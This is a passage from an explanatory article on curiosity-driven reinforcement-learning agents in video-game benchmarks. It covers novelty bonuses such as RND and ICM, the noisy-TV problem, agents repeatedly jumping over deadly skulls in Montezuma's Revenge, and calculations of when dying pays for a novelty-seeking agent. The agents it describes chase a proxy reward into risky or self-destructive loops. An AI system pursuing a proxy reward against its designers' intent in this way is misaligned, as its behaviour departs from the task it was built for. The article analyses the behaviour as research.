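# Documented risky and self-destructive behaviour of curiosity-driven agents in video-game benchmarks

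## What are curiosity-driven agents, and what counts as death in these games?

Curiosity-driven agents are computer programs that learn by trial and error and earn reward for meeting something new or hard to predict. Researchers developed them for tasks in which ordinary reward is too rare to learn from, and tested them mainly on old video games. These included Atari 2600 games, the shooter Doom and especially Montezuma's Revenge, a 1980s platform game full of traps. In some of these tests the agents behaved in ways that look reckless. One jumped back and forth over a skull that kills on contact, and another, according to a press account, died on purpose to see a new screen. How much these reports show depends on what reward the agent was learning from and on whether "death" means a lost life, the end of a game or a restart, since learning programs handle these events differently.

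### Learning from reward

The agents are trained by reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour from reward alone. At each time step, the agent receives an observation x, which in these games is the picture on the screen, and takes an action, such as jumping or moving left. The game then returns the next observation and a reward, a number that usually reflects a change in the score. The agent chooses each action from its observations using a rule called the policy, which in the systems discussed here is a neural network. A learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

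An agent that counted only the next reward would never cross a room to fetch a key. The quantity to maximise is therefore the return, a sum over future rewards in which later ones weigh less:

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight given to future rewards falls with delay. An Atari agent typically makes about fifteen decisions per second of play, so a reward half a minute away is about 450 steps ahead. That reward keeps about 1 per cent of its value with γ = 0.99 and about 64 per cent with γ = 0.999. Most systems also learn a value function alongside the policy, which estimates the return the agent can expect from a given observation onwards. If an action turns out better than the value function predicted, the algorithm makes that action more likely.

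This works well only when rewards are frequent. In Montezuma's Revenge, rewards are hundreds of steps apart even under perfect play. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent acting at random finds the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves that room once every few million. Until the agent gets a reward, the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. OpenAI, where Burda and Edwards did this work, says that Montezuma's Revenge was the only game in which DQN, an early and influential Atari-playing program, got 0 per cent of the average human score.

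A programmer could write a denser reward by hand, with points for every step towards the key, but would have to do so again for every game. The usual alternative is to add a bonus that the agent computes for itself:

r = e + i

Here e is the extrinsic reward, which the environment supplies, and i is the intrinsic reward, or novelty bonus. Burda and Edwards's team adjusted both rewards before adding them. They clipped the game's rewards to between −1 and 1, so that a large reward counted no more than a small one. They also rescaled the bonus to keep its size steady and gave the extrinsic reward twice the weight of the bonus.

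Some experiments leave out e, the game's own reward. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on the bonus alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. One version scored higher than random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games. The term "curiosity-driven agent" covers both designs, but when dangerous behaviour forfeits points, only an agent that learns from the sum of e and the bonus loses reward for those points.

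### How the bonus measures novelty

The oldest kind of bonus rests on counting. If n(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, the bonus is

i = 1/n(s) or i = 1/√n(s)

On the hundredth visit to a place, a bonus of 1/N is 0.01 and a bonus of 1/√N is 0.1, where N is the number of visits, so the square root keeps familiar places attractive for longer. Counting works in a small maze but fails on raw screens, because a difference of a few pixels makes nearly every screen unique and nearly every count equal to one. Researchers have replaced true counts with pseudo-counts, which come from a statistical model of past screens and treat similar screens as repeat visits. In 2016, a DQN agent with a pseudo-count bonus reached 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge.

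A different approach pays the agent for errors of prediction. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, built the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), which has two parts. An inverse model learns to infer, from the screens before and after a step, which action the agent took. In the process it compresses each screen x into a list of features φ(x), and since only the effects of actions help with the inference, the features tend to leave out everything else. A forward model then takes the features of the present screen together with the action and predicts the features of the next screen, x′. The bonus is the squared error of that prediction:

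i = (η/2) ‖φ̂(x′) − φ(x′)‖²

The hat marks the prediction, the double bars denote the distance between the two lists of numbers, and η is a positive scaling constant. A transition that the agent has been through a thousand times gives a small error and so a small bonus. In a Doom maze whose goal lay 270 steps from the start, the learning algorithm never succeeded alone but reached a success rate of 100 per cent with ICM.

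The large-scale study kept the forward model but varied the features, and found that features from an untrained network with random weights were often nearly as useful as learned ones. Learned inverse-model features did better than random features in 55 per cent of the Atari games.

Random network distillation (RND), the method of the other 2018 paper, takes the random network further and drops the prediction of the future altogether. It uses a target network f, whose random weights never change and which turns any screen into a fixed list of numbers, and a predictor network f̂, which learns to reproduce those numbers on the screens that the agent has visited. The bonus is the error that remains:

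i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

with x the screen on which the agent has just arrived. The target's numbers have no meaning of their own. They work because a neural network tends to be accurate on pictures like those in its training data and inaccurate on others, so a large error marks an unfamiliar screen.

Burda and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor mostly on zeros, mixed in a varying number of examples of another digit, and measured the error on new examples of that digit. The error fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose, as a count-like bonus should. Ordinary training also did not teach the predictor to copy the target on every possible input, which addresses the objection that a good enough optimiser would do so and nothing would ever look new again.

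None of these formulas contains a term for harm. A skull or a pit affects the bonus only through how often the agent has seen a certain screen, or how well a network predicts it. RND bases the bonus on the screen the agent reaches, regardless of how it got there, whereas ICM bases it on the step from one screen to the next, given the action.

### The noisy-TV problem

Prediction error has a well-known weakness as a reward. If an environment contains a television showing static, the next frame is always unpredictable, so the error never falls and the agent earns the most reward by watching the screen forever. Pathak and colleagues credit this example to Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of artificial curiosity. A coin that the agent could flip repeatedly would have the same effect. OpenAI tested the idea in a simulated maze with a television that played random channels, and the agent got stuck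 watching it. ICM offers partial protection because its features tend to leave out what the agent cannot influence. When Pathak's team filled 40 per cent of the picture with white noise, the ICM agent still solved its maze. The protection fails if the agent's own actions cause the randomness, for instance if it can change the channel with a remote control.

RND is designed to reward novelty without rewarding other causes of prediction error. A predictor can be wrong because it has seen few similar examples, which is the novelty the bonus should capture. It can also be wrong because the outcome is random, or because it lacks the information or capacity to get the answer right, and these errors produce the noisy-TV problem. In RND, the right answer is a fixed function of the current screen, so it isn't random, and the predictor can in principle represent that function. The paper's comparison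 on Montezuma's Revenge supports this design. With everything else equal, an agent whose bonus came from predicting the next screen ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because random disturbance of its controls made it impossible to predict which room the next step would leave it in. It averaged 400 points, while RND averaged 8,152.

OpenAI later described RND as immune to the problem, a claim that now looks too strong. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), who use RND themselves in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, warn that it can keep assigning high novelty to random observations. This is probably because every frame of static is a new picture, and the predictor may be inaccurate on each one even though the target's output for it is fixed. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), one attempt to solve the problem, bases the bonus on learning progress, which measures how much the predictions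 improve rather than how wrong they are.

### The games

The Atari experiments run on the Arcade Learning Environment, a software platform that gives a program the console's screen and controls. The agent usually receives the last four frames as small grey images and chooses an action every fourth frame. The original games are deterministic, meaning the same button presses always produce the same game, so a program could succeed by memorising one long sequence. To prevent that, researchers use sticky actions, where the console repeats the agent's previous action instead of its new one with a fixed probability (0.25 in the RND experiments). Because this can delay a jump, an agent that spends its time beside deadly objects will sometimes die by accident, and a single death is not enough to judge whether its policy is reckless.

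In Montezuma's Revenge the player guides an explorer called Panama Joe through an underground pyramid. The first level has 24 rooms, laid out as a triangle with the start near the top. Joe has several lives and many ways to lose them. Skulls roll or bounce across the floors, laser gates switch on and off, and bridges vanish underfoot. Some rooms hold spiders or snakes, and a long enough fall also kills. *JAXtari* (2026), a fast and modifiable rebuild of the Atari platform, has one switch that removes all enemies and another that disables fall damage. The player scores points by picking up objects such as keys and gems, opening doors, and using a sword found along the way to kill an enemy.

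Besides surviving the level's dangers, the player has to ration keys. There are four keys and six doors, each key opens only one door, and the last room is behind two doors. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, calculate that a player must collect at least three keys, save two of them until almost the end, and visit at least 15 rooms. An agent that opens every door it meets earns points quickly but is left without the keys it needs to finish.

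In 2018, RND's mean score of 8,152 made it, to its designers' knowledge, the first method to beat the average human score of 4,753 without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Within weeks, Stanley and Clune (2018) announced a higher-scoring method in *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*. In 2026, Mhammedi and Cohan reached a mean of 196,312, a record among methods without built-in knowledge of the game, compared with 43,791 for the comparable version of Go-Explore. But their program is allowed to return to saved positions during training, so dying doesn't force it to start over. Agents that can't do this still score far lower. In October 2026, Lintunen and Machado reported a mean of 4,187 for their agent Wayfarer and 1,829 for DreamerV3, a leading general-purpose agent. Both trained on 200 million frames, about a tenth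 of what most of the RND experiments used.

In Pitfall!, the player searches for treasure in a jungle of very similar-looking screens. Pools can kill the player, but a hole in the ground only drops the player into a tunnel with a ladder back up, and a rolling barrel only takes away points. Rewards are so rare that neither RND nor the same algorithm without a bonus found a single positive one. Doing nothing scores zero and random play scores about −229, so an agent that learns from the score alone has an incentive to stay still.

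VizDoom, a research platform based on the shooter Doom, has a set of separate scenarios, and only some of them can kill the agent. Some have armed monsters or a floor that drains the agent's health, while others are plain mazes. The 2017 ICM paper used a maze of nine rooms joined by corridors, in which the agent had to find a vest and could only move forward, left or right, or stand still. An episode ended when the agent found the vest or after 2,100 steps, and the paper mentions no enemies or traps in the maze. Its VizDoom results are therefore not evidence for or against the idea that curiosity leads agents into mortal danger. The paper's other game, Super Mario Bros., does have enemies that can kill the agent.

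### Lives, game over and reset

In a game with several lives, "the agent died" can mean either that the agent lost a life or that it reached game over. If the agent loses a life but has others left, the character reappears, the score stands, and play continues. Losing the last life leads to game over, which normally ends the episode, meaning one complete run from start to finish. A reset then returns the agent to a starting state.

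A game can reset without a death if it reaches the time limit, which was 18,000 frames (about five minutes of play) in the RND experiments and thirty minutes in Lintunen and Machado's. Mhammedi and Cohan use "reset" to mean that the program restores any position it has saved, perhaps one deep inside the pyramid, rather than returning to the first room.

The learning algorithm detects the end of a game from the end-of-episode signal, a flag that programmers often name "done". The flag is separate from anything on the screen, and researchers decide which events set it. Some set it whenever the agent loses a life, so each life is a separate episode. Others set it only at game over, or never set it.

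What the flag changes is the sum that the agent maximises. In an episodic return the sum stops with the game. If the game ends at step T, the return from step t onwards is

G = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + … + γ^{T−t} r_T

and nothing after T counts. A non-episodic return has no last term. The reward from the first step of the next game takes its place directly after r_T, with the next power of γ in front of it, and the sum runs on through that game and the ones that follow.

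The difference between episodic and non-episodic returns is small in the code. The RND program learns from segments of 128 steps and uses the value function to estimate the return beyond each segment. When a game ends, the program counts everything afterwards as zero if the return is episodic, or uses the estimated value of the new game's opening screen if it is non-episodic. OpenAI describes a bug in which an array zeroed by mistake made the extrinsic return non-episodic instead of episodic. The team noticed only because the value estimates rose and fell suspiciously regularly.

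The studies introduced so far differ widely in these settings, as does *TopoExplore* (2026), a recent exploration method tested on Montezuma's Revenge.

| Work | Treatment of death |
|---|---|
| Pathak and colleagues, VizDoom maze | No death among the endings; an episode ends at the vest or after 2,100 steps |
| Burda and colleagues, large-scale study | No end-of-episode signal; the return runs on through game over |
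| Burda and colleagues, RND | A lost life does not end the episode; game over stops the extrinsic return but not the intrinsic one |
| *TopoExplore* | A lost life ends the episode |
| Mhammedi and Cohan, search phase | A lost life counts as failure, and the program restores a saved position |
| Lintunen and Machado | The agent gets no information about lives beyond what the screen shows |

The RND agent thus maximises two returns at once. It estimates the extrinsic return with one value function, V_E, and the intrinsic return with another, V_I, and acts on their sum. In most of the experiments the discount factor is 0.999 for the score and 0.99 for novelty, so the agent takes account of points a minute ahead but hardly any novelty beyond the next half-minute. When it touches a skull with lives to spare, both returns continue, so it loses only the reward it would otherwise have collected.

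## What did the curious agent do around deadly objects in Montezuma's Revenge?

The best-known report of a curiosity-driven agent seeking out danger is a four-sentence passage in the RND paper headed "Dancing with skulls". Burda and colleagues noticed that once their agent had run out of points it could reliably collect, it often kept going back to objects that could kill it (death here means the loss of one life). They suggested a reason for this behaviour but did not test it. The paper's graph of the novelty bonus during one game and its results for two comparison agents are also relevant.

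### How well the agent played

Burda's team trained the agent with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. In most runs, the agent played 128 copies of the game in parallel. It took 128 steps in each copy, updated its networks on that experience, and repeated the cycle 30,000 times, for a total of about 490 million decisions, or 1.97 billion frames of play.

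One comparison agent used PPO with no bonus at all. The other was the agent whose bonus came from predicting the next screen.

| Player | Mean score, Montezuma's Revenge | Mean score, Pitfall! | Habit that Burda and colleagues describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 8,152 | −3 | Repeated contact with dangerous objects, in both games |
| PPO without a bonus | 2,497 | 0 | None |
| Next-screen prediction | 400 | 0 | Movement back and forth between two rooms; similar behaviour in Pitfall! |
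| Average human | 4,753 | 6,464 | |

Scores varied widely between runs, because much depended on a few early choices, such as whether the agent left the first room to the left or to the right. With 1,024 parallel games, which gave the agent more experience per update, the mean score rose to 10,070. One run with 32 games visited all 24 rooms and once passed the first level, for a best score of 17,500. An agent with scores like these had learned to get past skulls and laser gates, so it probably didn't spend time beside them out of clumsiness.

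### What Burda and colleagues saw

The agent first obtained all the points it knew how to obtain reliably, which Burda and colleagues judged from V_E, the agent's own estimate of the score still to come. It then often settled into a pattern of "interacting with potentially dangerous objects". It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues observed similar behaviour in Pitfall! but did not name the objects involved.

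The timing fits how the agent combines its two rewards, although this is an inference that the paper doesn't state. Game over forfeits any points still within reach. Once V_E is close to zero, there is almost nothing left to forfeit, and only the novelty bonus steers the policy. In Pitfall!, RND never found a positive reward, so the agent was in that position from the start of every game. Its mean score of −3 suggests that it seldom touched the rolling barrels, which take away points, but we can't tell from the score how often it drowned.

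The RND agent's jumping over the skull was odd only because it continued after the agent had learned the jump and had nothing to gain on the other side. The agent had to master the jump to score at all. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes how the player reaches the key in the first room by going down to the lowest platform, jumping over the skull as it comes close, and climbing a ladder. A novelty bonus helps the agent learn the jump because it rewards repeated attempts. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) explains that intrinsic rewards encourage an agent to stay in a state or return to it, and that designers make them decay so that the encouragement lasts only until the agent has enough samples.

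### The bonus at deaths and narrow escapes

The paper's opening graph plots the RND bonus over a single episode, the first in which the agent picked up the torch. To reach it, the agent passed through 17 rooms, opened two doors, and collected gems, keys, a sword and an amulet. Burda and colleagues numbered points along the curve and matched many of the spikes to events in the game. The agent lost a life at four of the numbered points, narrowly escaped an enemy at eight, passed a difficult obstacle at three, and picked up an object at two. One of the pickups coincided with a lost life. The largest spike came from the torch, which was new to the agent. The smaller ones came from relatively rare events that the agent had already experienced several times.

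The graph is good evidence that the bonus can be high both when the agent dies and when it nearly dies. RND has no separate input for danger or lives, so the spike when the agent dies presumably comes from unusual frames around that moment, such as Joe falling to his death.

The graph is weaker evidence about what the agent was trying to do. It covers one episode, which the researchers chose because of the torch, and in that episode the agent was making progress rather than dancing. A spike also shows a reward the agent received, but the policy depends on the return the agent has learned to expect from an action. The agent doesn't necessarily learn to repeat an accident that once produced a large bonus.

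Burda and colleagues describe behaviour that fits an agent seeking danger rather than death, and they do not report that it died on purpose. An agent that seeks danger times its jump to land beyond the skull because it has to survive in order to jump again, whereas one that seeks death can simply walk into the skull.

Some deaths would happen anyway. Sticky actions delay one in four of the jumps that the agent tries to start at the last safe moment, and Joe can't correct a mistake in the air. *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (2020) notes that once he steps off the top platform, he falls to his death while the game keeps accepting actions that have no effect. A mistimed jump may therefore doom Joe several steps before he touches the skull. Until the collision, a doomed jump looks much like a successful one on screen, so the two probably earn similar bonuses.

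### What nobody counted

The paper doesn't give the RND agent's death rate, how long the dancing lasted, or the share of episodes in which it occurred, beyond "frequently". The data for such counts existed, since games were capped at 18,000 frames and a run of 1.97 billion frames therefore contained at least 109,000 games.

Without a death rate, the description "jump back and forth over a moving skull" could fit either an agent that has the danger well under control or a reckless one. If each jump kills with probability p, the chance of surviving k jumps is (1 − p)^k. An agent with p = 0.001 survives a hundred jumps about 90 per cent of the time, while one with p = 0.02 does so about 13 per cent of the time.

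The paper also lacks a control, because Burda and colleagues trained PPO without a bonus but did not report how that agent behaved around skulls. A control matters here because agents without a curiosity bonus can also be careless in this game. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) trained DQN, the early Atari program, from starting points taken from human play. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent learned to climb to the first key but did not learn to avoid monsters. The paper attributes this mostly to the scoring, since the game takes away no points for a lost life. In Private Eye, where touching certain objects does lose points, the same kind of agent avoided them well, even when they moved fast and unpredictably.

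Part of the RND agent's indifference to skulls may therefore come from the score rather than from curiosity. The 2016 result doesn't account for all of it, because an agent can fail to avoid monsters without repeatedly returning to them. To find out how much the curiosity bonus adds, someone would have to count how often otherwise identical agents visit the skull with and without the bonus.

### Does rarity explain the dancing?

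Burda and colleagues suggested that the behaviour "might be related" to how difficult dangerous states are to reach. The agent seldom reaches them, so it has less past experience of them than of safer states, and the predictor remains inaccurate on them.

A count-based bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of visits, shows the size of the effect. If the agent has walked along a safe corridor 1,000,000 times and has been in mid-jump over a skull 200 times, the corridor earns 1/√1,000,000 = 0.001 and the jump earns 1/√200 ≈ 0.071, about 71 times as much. This is only an analogy for RND. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that the speed at which RND's bonus shrinks with repeated visits is not well defined, since it depends on how the network learns.

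Rarity can explain why the agent starts to dance, but it can't by itself explain why the habit lasts, because dancing makes the rare state common. Suppose the agent jumps the skull once every two seconds in all 128 games. After about two and a half minutes of play, the count reaches 10,000 and the bonus is down to 0.01. After a little more than four hours, the count reaches 1,000,000 and the bonus for jumping is no larger than the bonus for the corridor. Training lasts about 71 hours of play in each game, so at this rate the advantage would be gone after 6 per cent of training.

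Other observations show the bonus fading as it should. When Burda and colleagues trained agents on the bonus alone, the agents interacted with some of the game's objects, but their scores did not stay high. The researchers attributed this to agents having no incentive to continue such interactions once they become repetitive. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) gives a similar explanation for a sudden drop in RND's performance after about 400,000 steps in a small maze: nothing in the maze was novel any more, so the agent had no incentive to do anything. If the bonus for picking up a key fades with repetition, the bonus for jumping over a skull should too.

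A fading bonus is still not the same as no bonus. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) shows that with a bonus of 1/√n, every policy's total return is infinite and every policy's long-run average is zero. The arithmetic is easy to follow for an agent that repeats a single jump forever. Its first N jumps earn

1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√N ≈ 2√N

which is about 200 after 10,000 jumps and about 2,000 after a million. The total grows without limit even though each jump is worth less than the one before. Over an endless future without discounting, neither measure gives the agent a reason to prefer new rooms to the same skull. The RND agent does discount, so for that agent the choice depends on which of the options nearby has the larger bonus at the time.

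### What could keep the habit going

Several mechanisms could keep a skull more rewarding than a corridor after thousands of jumps. All of them are inferences from the experiment's design, and nobody appears to have tested them on this behaviour.

The most plausible explanation is that a moving object creates a greater variety of images. The RND predictor receives one grey image at a time, so each combination of Joe's position and the skull's position gives it a slightly different image to learn. If Joe can be in 40 places in a corridor, the empty corridor produces 40 images, and adding a skull that can be in 25 places raises that to 1,000. An agent that spends a million steps in each corridor, spread evenly across the images, sees each image 25,000 times without the skull and 1,000 times with it. If the bonus is one over the square root of the number of views, it is then 0.006 in the empty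 corridor and 0.032 in the one with the skull, about five times as high. The bonuses become equal only when the agent has spent 25 times as long with the skull. In practice the difference would be smaller, because training a neural network on one position of the skull also improves its predictions for the next one.

Le, Do and colleagues (2024) independently found evidence that moving figures keep the bonus up. In *Beyond Surprise*, they measured RND's average bonus in several rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. It was high even in a dark room where little else was visible, which they attributed to the movement of the figures there, Joe or a spider.

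We can't tell from Burda and colleagues' observation whether danger or variety attracted the agent, because every object they named in Montezuma's Revenge is both dangerous and changeable. An experiment in *JAXtari*, the modifiable rebuild of the Atari games, could separate the two. One option makes the snakes in Montezuma's Revenge move from side to side. Snakes are deadly whether they move or not, so if an RND agent spent more time near the moving ones, movement would be the attraction. Another option disables fall damage, which allows the opposite test because it removes the danger of a long fall but leaves the fall itself on the screen.

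Sticky actions add to the variety of encounters with the skull, because an agent that presses the same buttons at the same moment will jump a little earlier or later each time and so reach it at a different point in the jump. They don't, however, make RND's prediction task random.

Imperfect learning by the predictor may also explain the behaviour. Burda and colleagues list a cause of prediction error that RND's design doesn't remove: training may fail to find the best predictor the network could represent. A skull covers a small part of the image, so the predictor might learn the look of a room quickly but learn the skull's exact position slowly or never completely.

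Two settings in the program affect how long such leftover errors matter. In the runs with 128 games, the predictor trained on a random quarter of the agent's experience. In the count analogy, this turns 1/√n into 1/√(n/4) = 2/√n, which doubles the bonus for the skull and the corridor alike, so both stay novel for longer, as does everything else. The program also divided each bonus by a running estimate of how widely the intrinsic returns varied. As that estimate falls along with the errors, dividing by it scales the remaining errors back up, so even small ones can steer the policy.

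The agent may also dance because it has nothing better within reach. Its discount factor for novelty was 0.99, which makes distant discoveries almost worthless. Suppose a jump over the skull earns 0.01 and the agent jumps every 30 steps. The discounted value of continuing is

0.01 / (1 − 0.99³⁰) ≈ 0.038

If an undiscovered room lay 900 steps away, about a minute of play, and gave a bonus of 1 on each of a hundred successive steps, those bonuses would have a discounted value of only about 0.0075. The agent would get more discounted reward by staying with the skull, even though the new room contains far more novelty. The RND agent also failed to learn to reach the end of the level, because it got too little reward from saving its keys. Burda and colleagues concluded that RND handles local exploration, such as deciding whether to interact with an object or avoid it, but not exploration that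 requires coordinated decisions over a long time.

Giving the agent a longer horizon had mixed results. When Burda's team raised the discount factor for novelty to 0.999, agents trained on the bonus alone found more rooms, but agents that also learned from the score performed worse. *TopoExplore* describes another obstacle, called detachment, in which an agent can use up part of the bonus on the way to an unexplored area, drift off, and never find its way back. Such an agent would have only the familiar rooms left, and the skull may be the most rewarding thing in them.

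### The same kind of trap without danger

The agent that predicted the next screen, and got stuck moving between two rooms, shows that repetitive behaviour doesn't require a deadly object. Sticky actions made each crossing unpredictable, and the resulting error can't shrink with practice. Let a and b be the features of the two rooms, and p the probability that the next step leaves Joe in the room with features a. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average pa + (1 − p)b, which is wrong whichever room appears. The expected error is

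p(1 − p) ‖a − b‖²

With p = 0.25, this is about 19 per cent of the squared distance between the rooms' features, however many times Joe makes the crossing. An RND predictor at the same boundary only has to reproduce the output for the room Joe has already entered, which it can learn.

Later work confirms that this kind of bonus copes badly with randomness. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested several bonuses in a grid where some cells were unpredictable, and measured how well each agent learned to model the grid. An agent rewarded for raw prediction error failed completely. A variant that rewards improvement in prediction, which Jürgen Schmidhuber also proposed in 1991, did better, but its model was still less accurate than that of an agent that moved at random, with a mean error of 2.94 compared with 2.35.

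The two-room agent and the skull-dancing agent both repeated a short sequence of actions at a place where the bonus stayed high. The source of the bonus is known at the room boundary, where it has nothing to do with harm, but uncertain at the skull, where a mistake loses the agent a life.

### Later evidence

No published study appears to repeat the skull observation and count jumps or deaths. Researchers still run RND on Montezuma's Revenge, but mostly to compare scores. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, for example, RND needed 50 million steps to reach a non-trivial score, while a newer bonus based on learning progress needed 20 million. Such comparisons measure how fast an agent learns, but not what it does once it has no more points to earn.

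The nearest thing to a measurement comes from a different environment, Lava-Crossing, a small grid world in which the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. Le and colleagues trained the same PPO algorithm there with and without a bonus, so their experiment has a control, unlike the 2018 observation. After 10 million steps, they measured the average return over 128 episodes, multiplied by 100, in five runs of each agent.

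| Bonus | Average return × 100 | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0 | 1.7 |
| ICM | 56.2 | 40 |
| NGU, which adds a memory of the current episode | 42.2 | 40 |
| RND | 25.0 | 35 |

Every bonus made the agent worse at the task, and RND cut the return by two thirds. Le and colleagues say this happened because the curious agents are attracted to vivid, hard-to-predict states that kill them. Burda's team explained the dancing in much the same way.

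Le and colleagues measured returns but did not count deaths, so that explanation is a conjecture. An agent that wandered safely until time ran out would also have a low return. The standard deviation between runs was 35 around a mean of 25, which suggests that some RND agents learned the task and others hardly did, so the average doesn't describe a typical agent. PPO could already solve this task without a bonus, so adding one could help little and could easily distract the agent, whereas in Montezuma's Revenge the bonus more than tripled the score.

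Lava also differs from a skull in that it doesn't move. If curious agents really do die in lava more often, the variety created by movement can't be the full explanation, and the rarity of states near lava becomes a better candidate. Le and colleagues note that such areas look different from the agent's typical paths. Counting lava deaths with and without the bonus would help to decide between the two explanations.

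A more recent use of RND shows that its measure of novelty can guide exploration without making death rewarding. The program that Mhammedi and Cohan ran on Montezuma's Revenge in 2026 sends out groups of searchers that act almost at random. When at least one survives, the program picks the survivor with the highest score, using the RND error to break ties. It excludes searchers that have lost a life, however unfamiliar their last screen was, and restarts them from the winner's position. When Mhammedi and Cohan removed the RND error from the selection, exploration failed. If a whole group dies, the program goes back between 1 and 20 saved positions and tries again from there, which keeps some of its attempts close to difficult obstacles. It spends time near danger because the route leads past it, and it learns no policy during the search that could turn this into a habit.

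## When does dying pay for an agent rewarded for novelty?

The agent that danced with skulls had to survive each jump to make the next one. Dying is better for an agent only if it brings a larger discounted sum of rewards than staying alive. That depends on how novel death still is to the agent, how much novelty remains where the agent is, and whether its return includes rewards received after the reset. In this section, "death" means game over followed by a reset, unless the text specifies a lost life.

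### The condition for choosing death

Suppose an agent learns only from a novelty bonus and can either die or stay alive at this step. Let b be the one-off bonus for dying, which might come from a rarely seen death animation or, as in the press account of an agent that died on purpose, from a Game Over screen. Let V(live) be the discounted sum of bonuses the agent can expect if it stays alive, and V(start) the discounted sum it can expect from the opening screen of a new game.

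With an episodic return, nothing after game over counts, so dying is worth b and no more. The agent does better to die if

b > V(live)

With a non-episodic return, the next game follows one step later and its value counts too, multiplied once by the discount factor γ. The agent does better to die if

b + γ V(start) > V(live)

Moving the middle term to the other side gives b > V(live) − γ V(start). The bonus for dying then only has to exceed the difference between the value of living on and the discounted value of returning to the start. Novelty bonuses are normally zero or positive, so V(start) can't be negative. A non-episodic agent will therefore accept death in every case where an episodic one would, and in some others.

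As an invented example, suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the agent's current room gives a novelty bonus of 0.01 per step. Staying there forever is worth 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1.0. The area around the start is more familiar and gives 0.004 per step, so staying there is worth 0.4. The nth death gives a bonus of 2/√n, which is 2 for the first death and 0.2 for the hundredth.

The episodic agent chooses death as long as the reward for the nth death, 2/√n, is greater than 1. This is true for the first three deaths, and at the fourth the two options are equal. The non-episodic agent chooses death as long as the reward is greater than 1 − 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.604. It stops after ten deaths, because the tenth gives a reward of 0.632 and the eleventh would give 0.603.

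If the present room becomes as dull as the start, at 0.004 per step, the episodic agent prefers dying as long as the bonus of 2/√n exceeds 0.4, which it does for the first 24 deaths. The non-episodic agent loses only one step of discounting by going back to the start, so it prefers dying as long as the bonus exceeds 0.004, which it does for about 250,000 deaths.

| Present room pays per step | Bonus that makes death pay, episodic | Deaths that pay | Bonus that makes death pay, non-episodic | Deaths that pay |
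|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 3 | 0.604 | 10 |
| 0.004 | 0.4 | 24 | 0.004 | about 250,000 |
| 0.003 | 0.3 | 44 | none | all |

Death therefore attracts a novelty-seeking agent when it is still new, or when the agent's surroundings are as dull as the start. In the extreme case in the last row, where the surroundings are duller than the start, the non-episodic agent gains by dying even when death brings no bonus, because death returns it to the start. Suppose the agent is in a dead end and an unexplored door is next to the starting point, 300 steps away. Walking back multiplies the value of the start by 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, while dying multiplies it by 0.99, so dying is worth about twenty times as much as walking.

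Ten deaths are very few in these experiments, because with 128 games running at once, the RND agent could die ten times before the algorithm had learned anything from them. By contrast, at one death every 450 steps, or half a minute of play, the agent would need almost a quarter of its 490 million decisions to reach a limit of 250,000 deaths. A lasting habit of dying is therefore much more likely to come from dull surroundings than from the novelty of death alone.

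### What the simple example leaves out

The bonus for seeing the room also fades with experience, usually faster than the bonus for dying, because an agent sees a room at every step but dies only occasionally. Dying therefore stays attractive for longer than one would expect from the table.

The example also gives the start a fixed value of 0.4, as though the agent never died again. If the agent can reach a deadly object 30 steps after the restart, the value of the start includes the bonuses from later deaths. In the first row of the table, this raises the non-episodic limit from 10 deaths to about 145. If the nearest deadly object is half a minute away, the discount factor shrinks the next bonus to about 1 per cent of its size and the limit hardly changes. Deadly objects close to the start are therefore the most likely to set off a cycle.

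Losing a life reduces the RND agent's expected return less than losing the game does, because both of its returns continue afterwards. The value of the place where the character reappears replaces V(start). If that is the same room, worth 1.0, dying loses the agent only one step of discounting, or 0.01. The bonus of 2/√n stays above 0.01 for almost 40,000 deaths, though this is an upper limit because each lost life also brings game over closer. The comparison suggests that an agent with lives to spare has little reason to be careful around a skull, even in a room that still yields novelty rewards.

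If the agent also learns from the score, game over deprives it of the points it could still have earned. Under the RND settings, those points count twice as much as the novelty bonus. Once no more points are within reach, the inequality for the bonus alone applies again.

### Alice and the secret room

Burda and colleagues chose a non-episodic return for the novelty bonus in RND, which reduces the penalty for dying, because they wanted the agent to take risks. Their example is Alice, a video-game player who wants to try a tricky manoeuvre that may lead to a secret room. She will probably get a game over, but if she succeeds, the discovery will satisfy her curiosity. An episodic model of Alice sets her future return to zero after a game over, which may make her too cautious. The actual penalty is that she has to replay the beginning, which bores her because she knows it well.

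The inequality can be adapted to her choice. Let p be the chance that the manoeuvre succeeds, and suppose that the secret room would be worth 3 to her, while staying where she is would be worth 1 and starting again 0.4. Leave out any bonus for dying. An episodic Alice tries the manoeuvre if

3p > 1

which requires a chance of success above 33 per cent. A non-episodic Alice tries it if

3p + (1 − p) × 0.99 × 0.4 > 1

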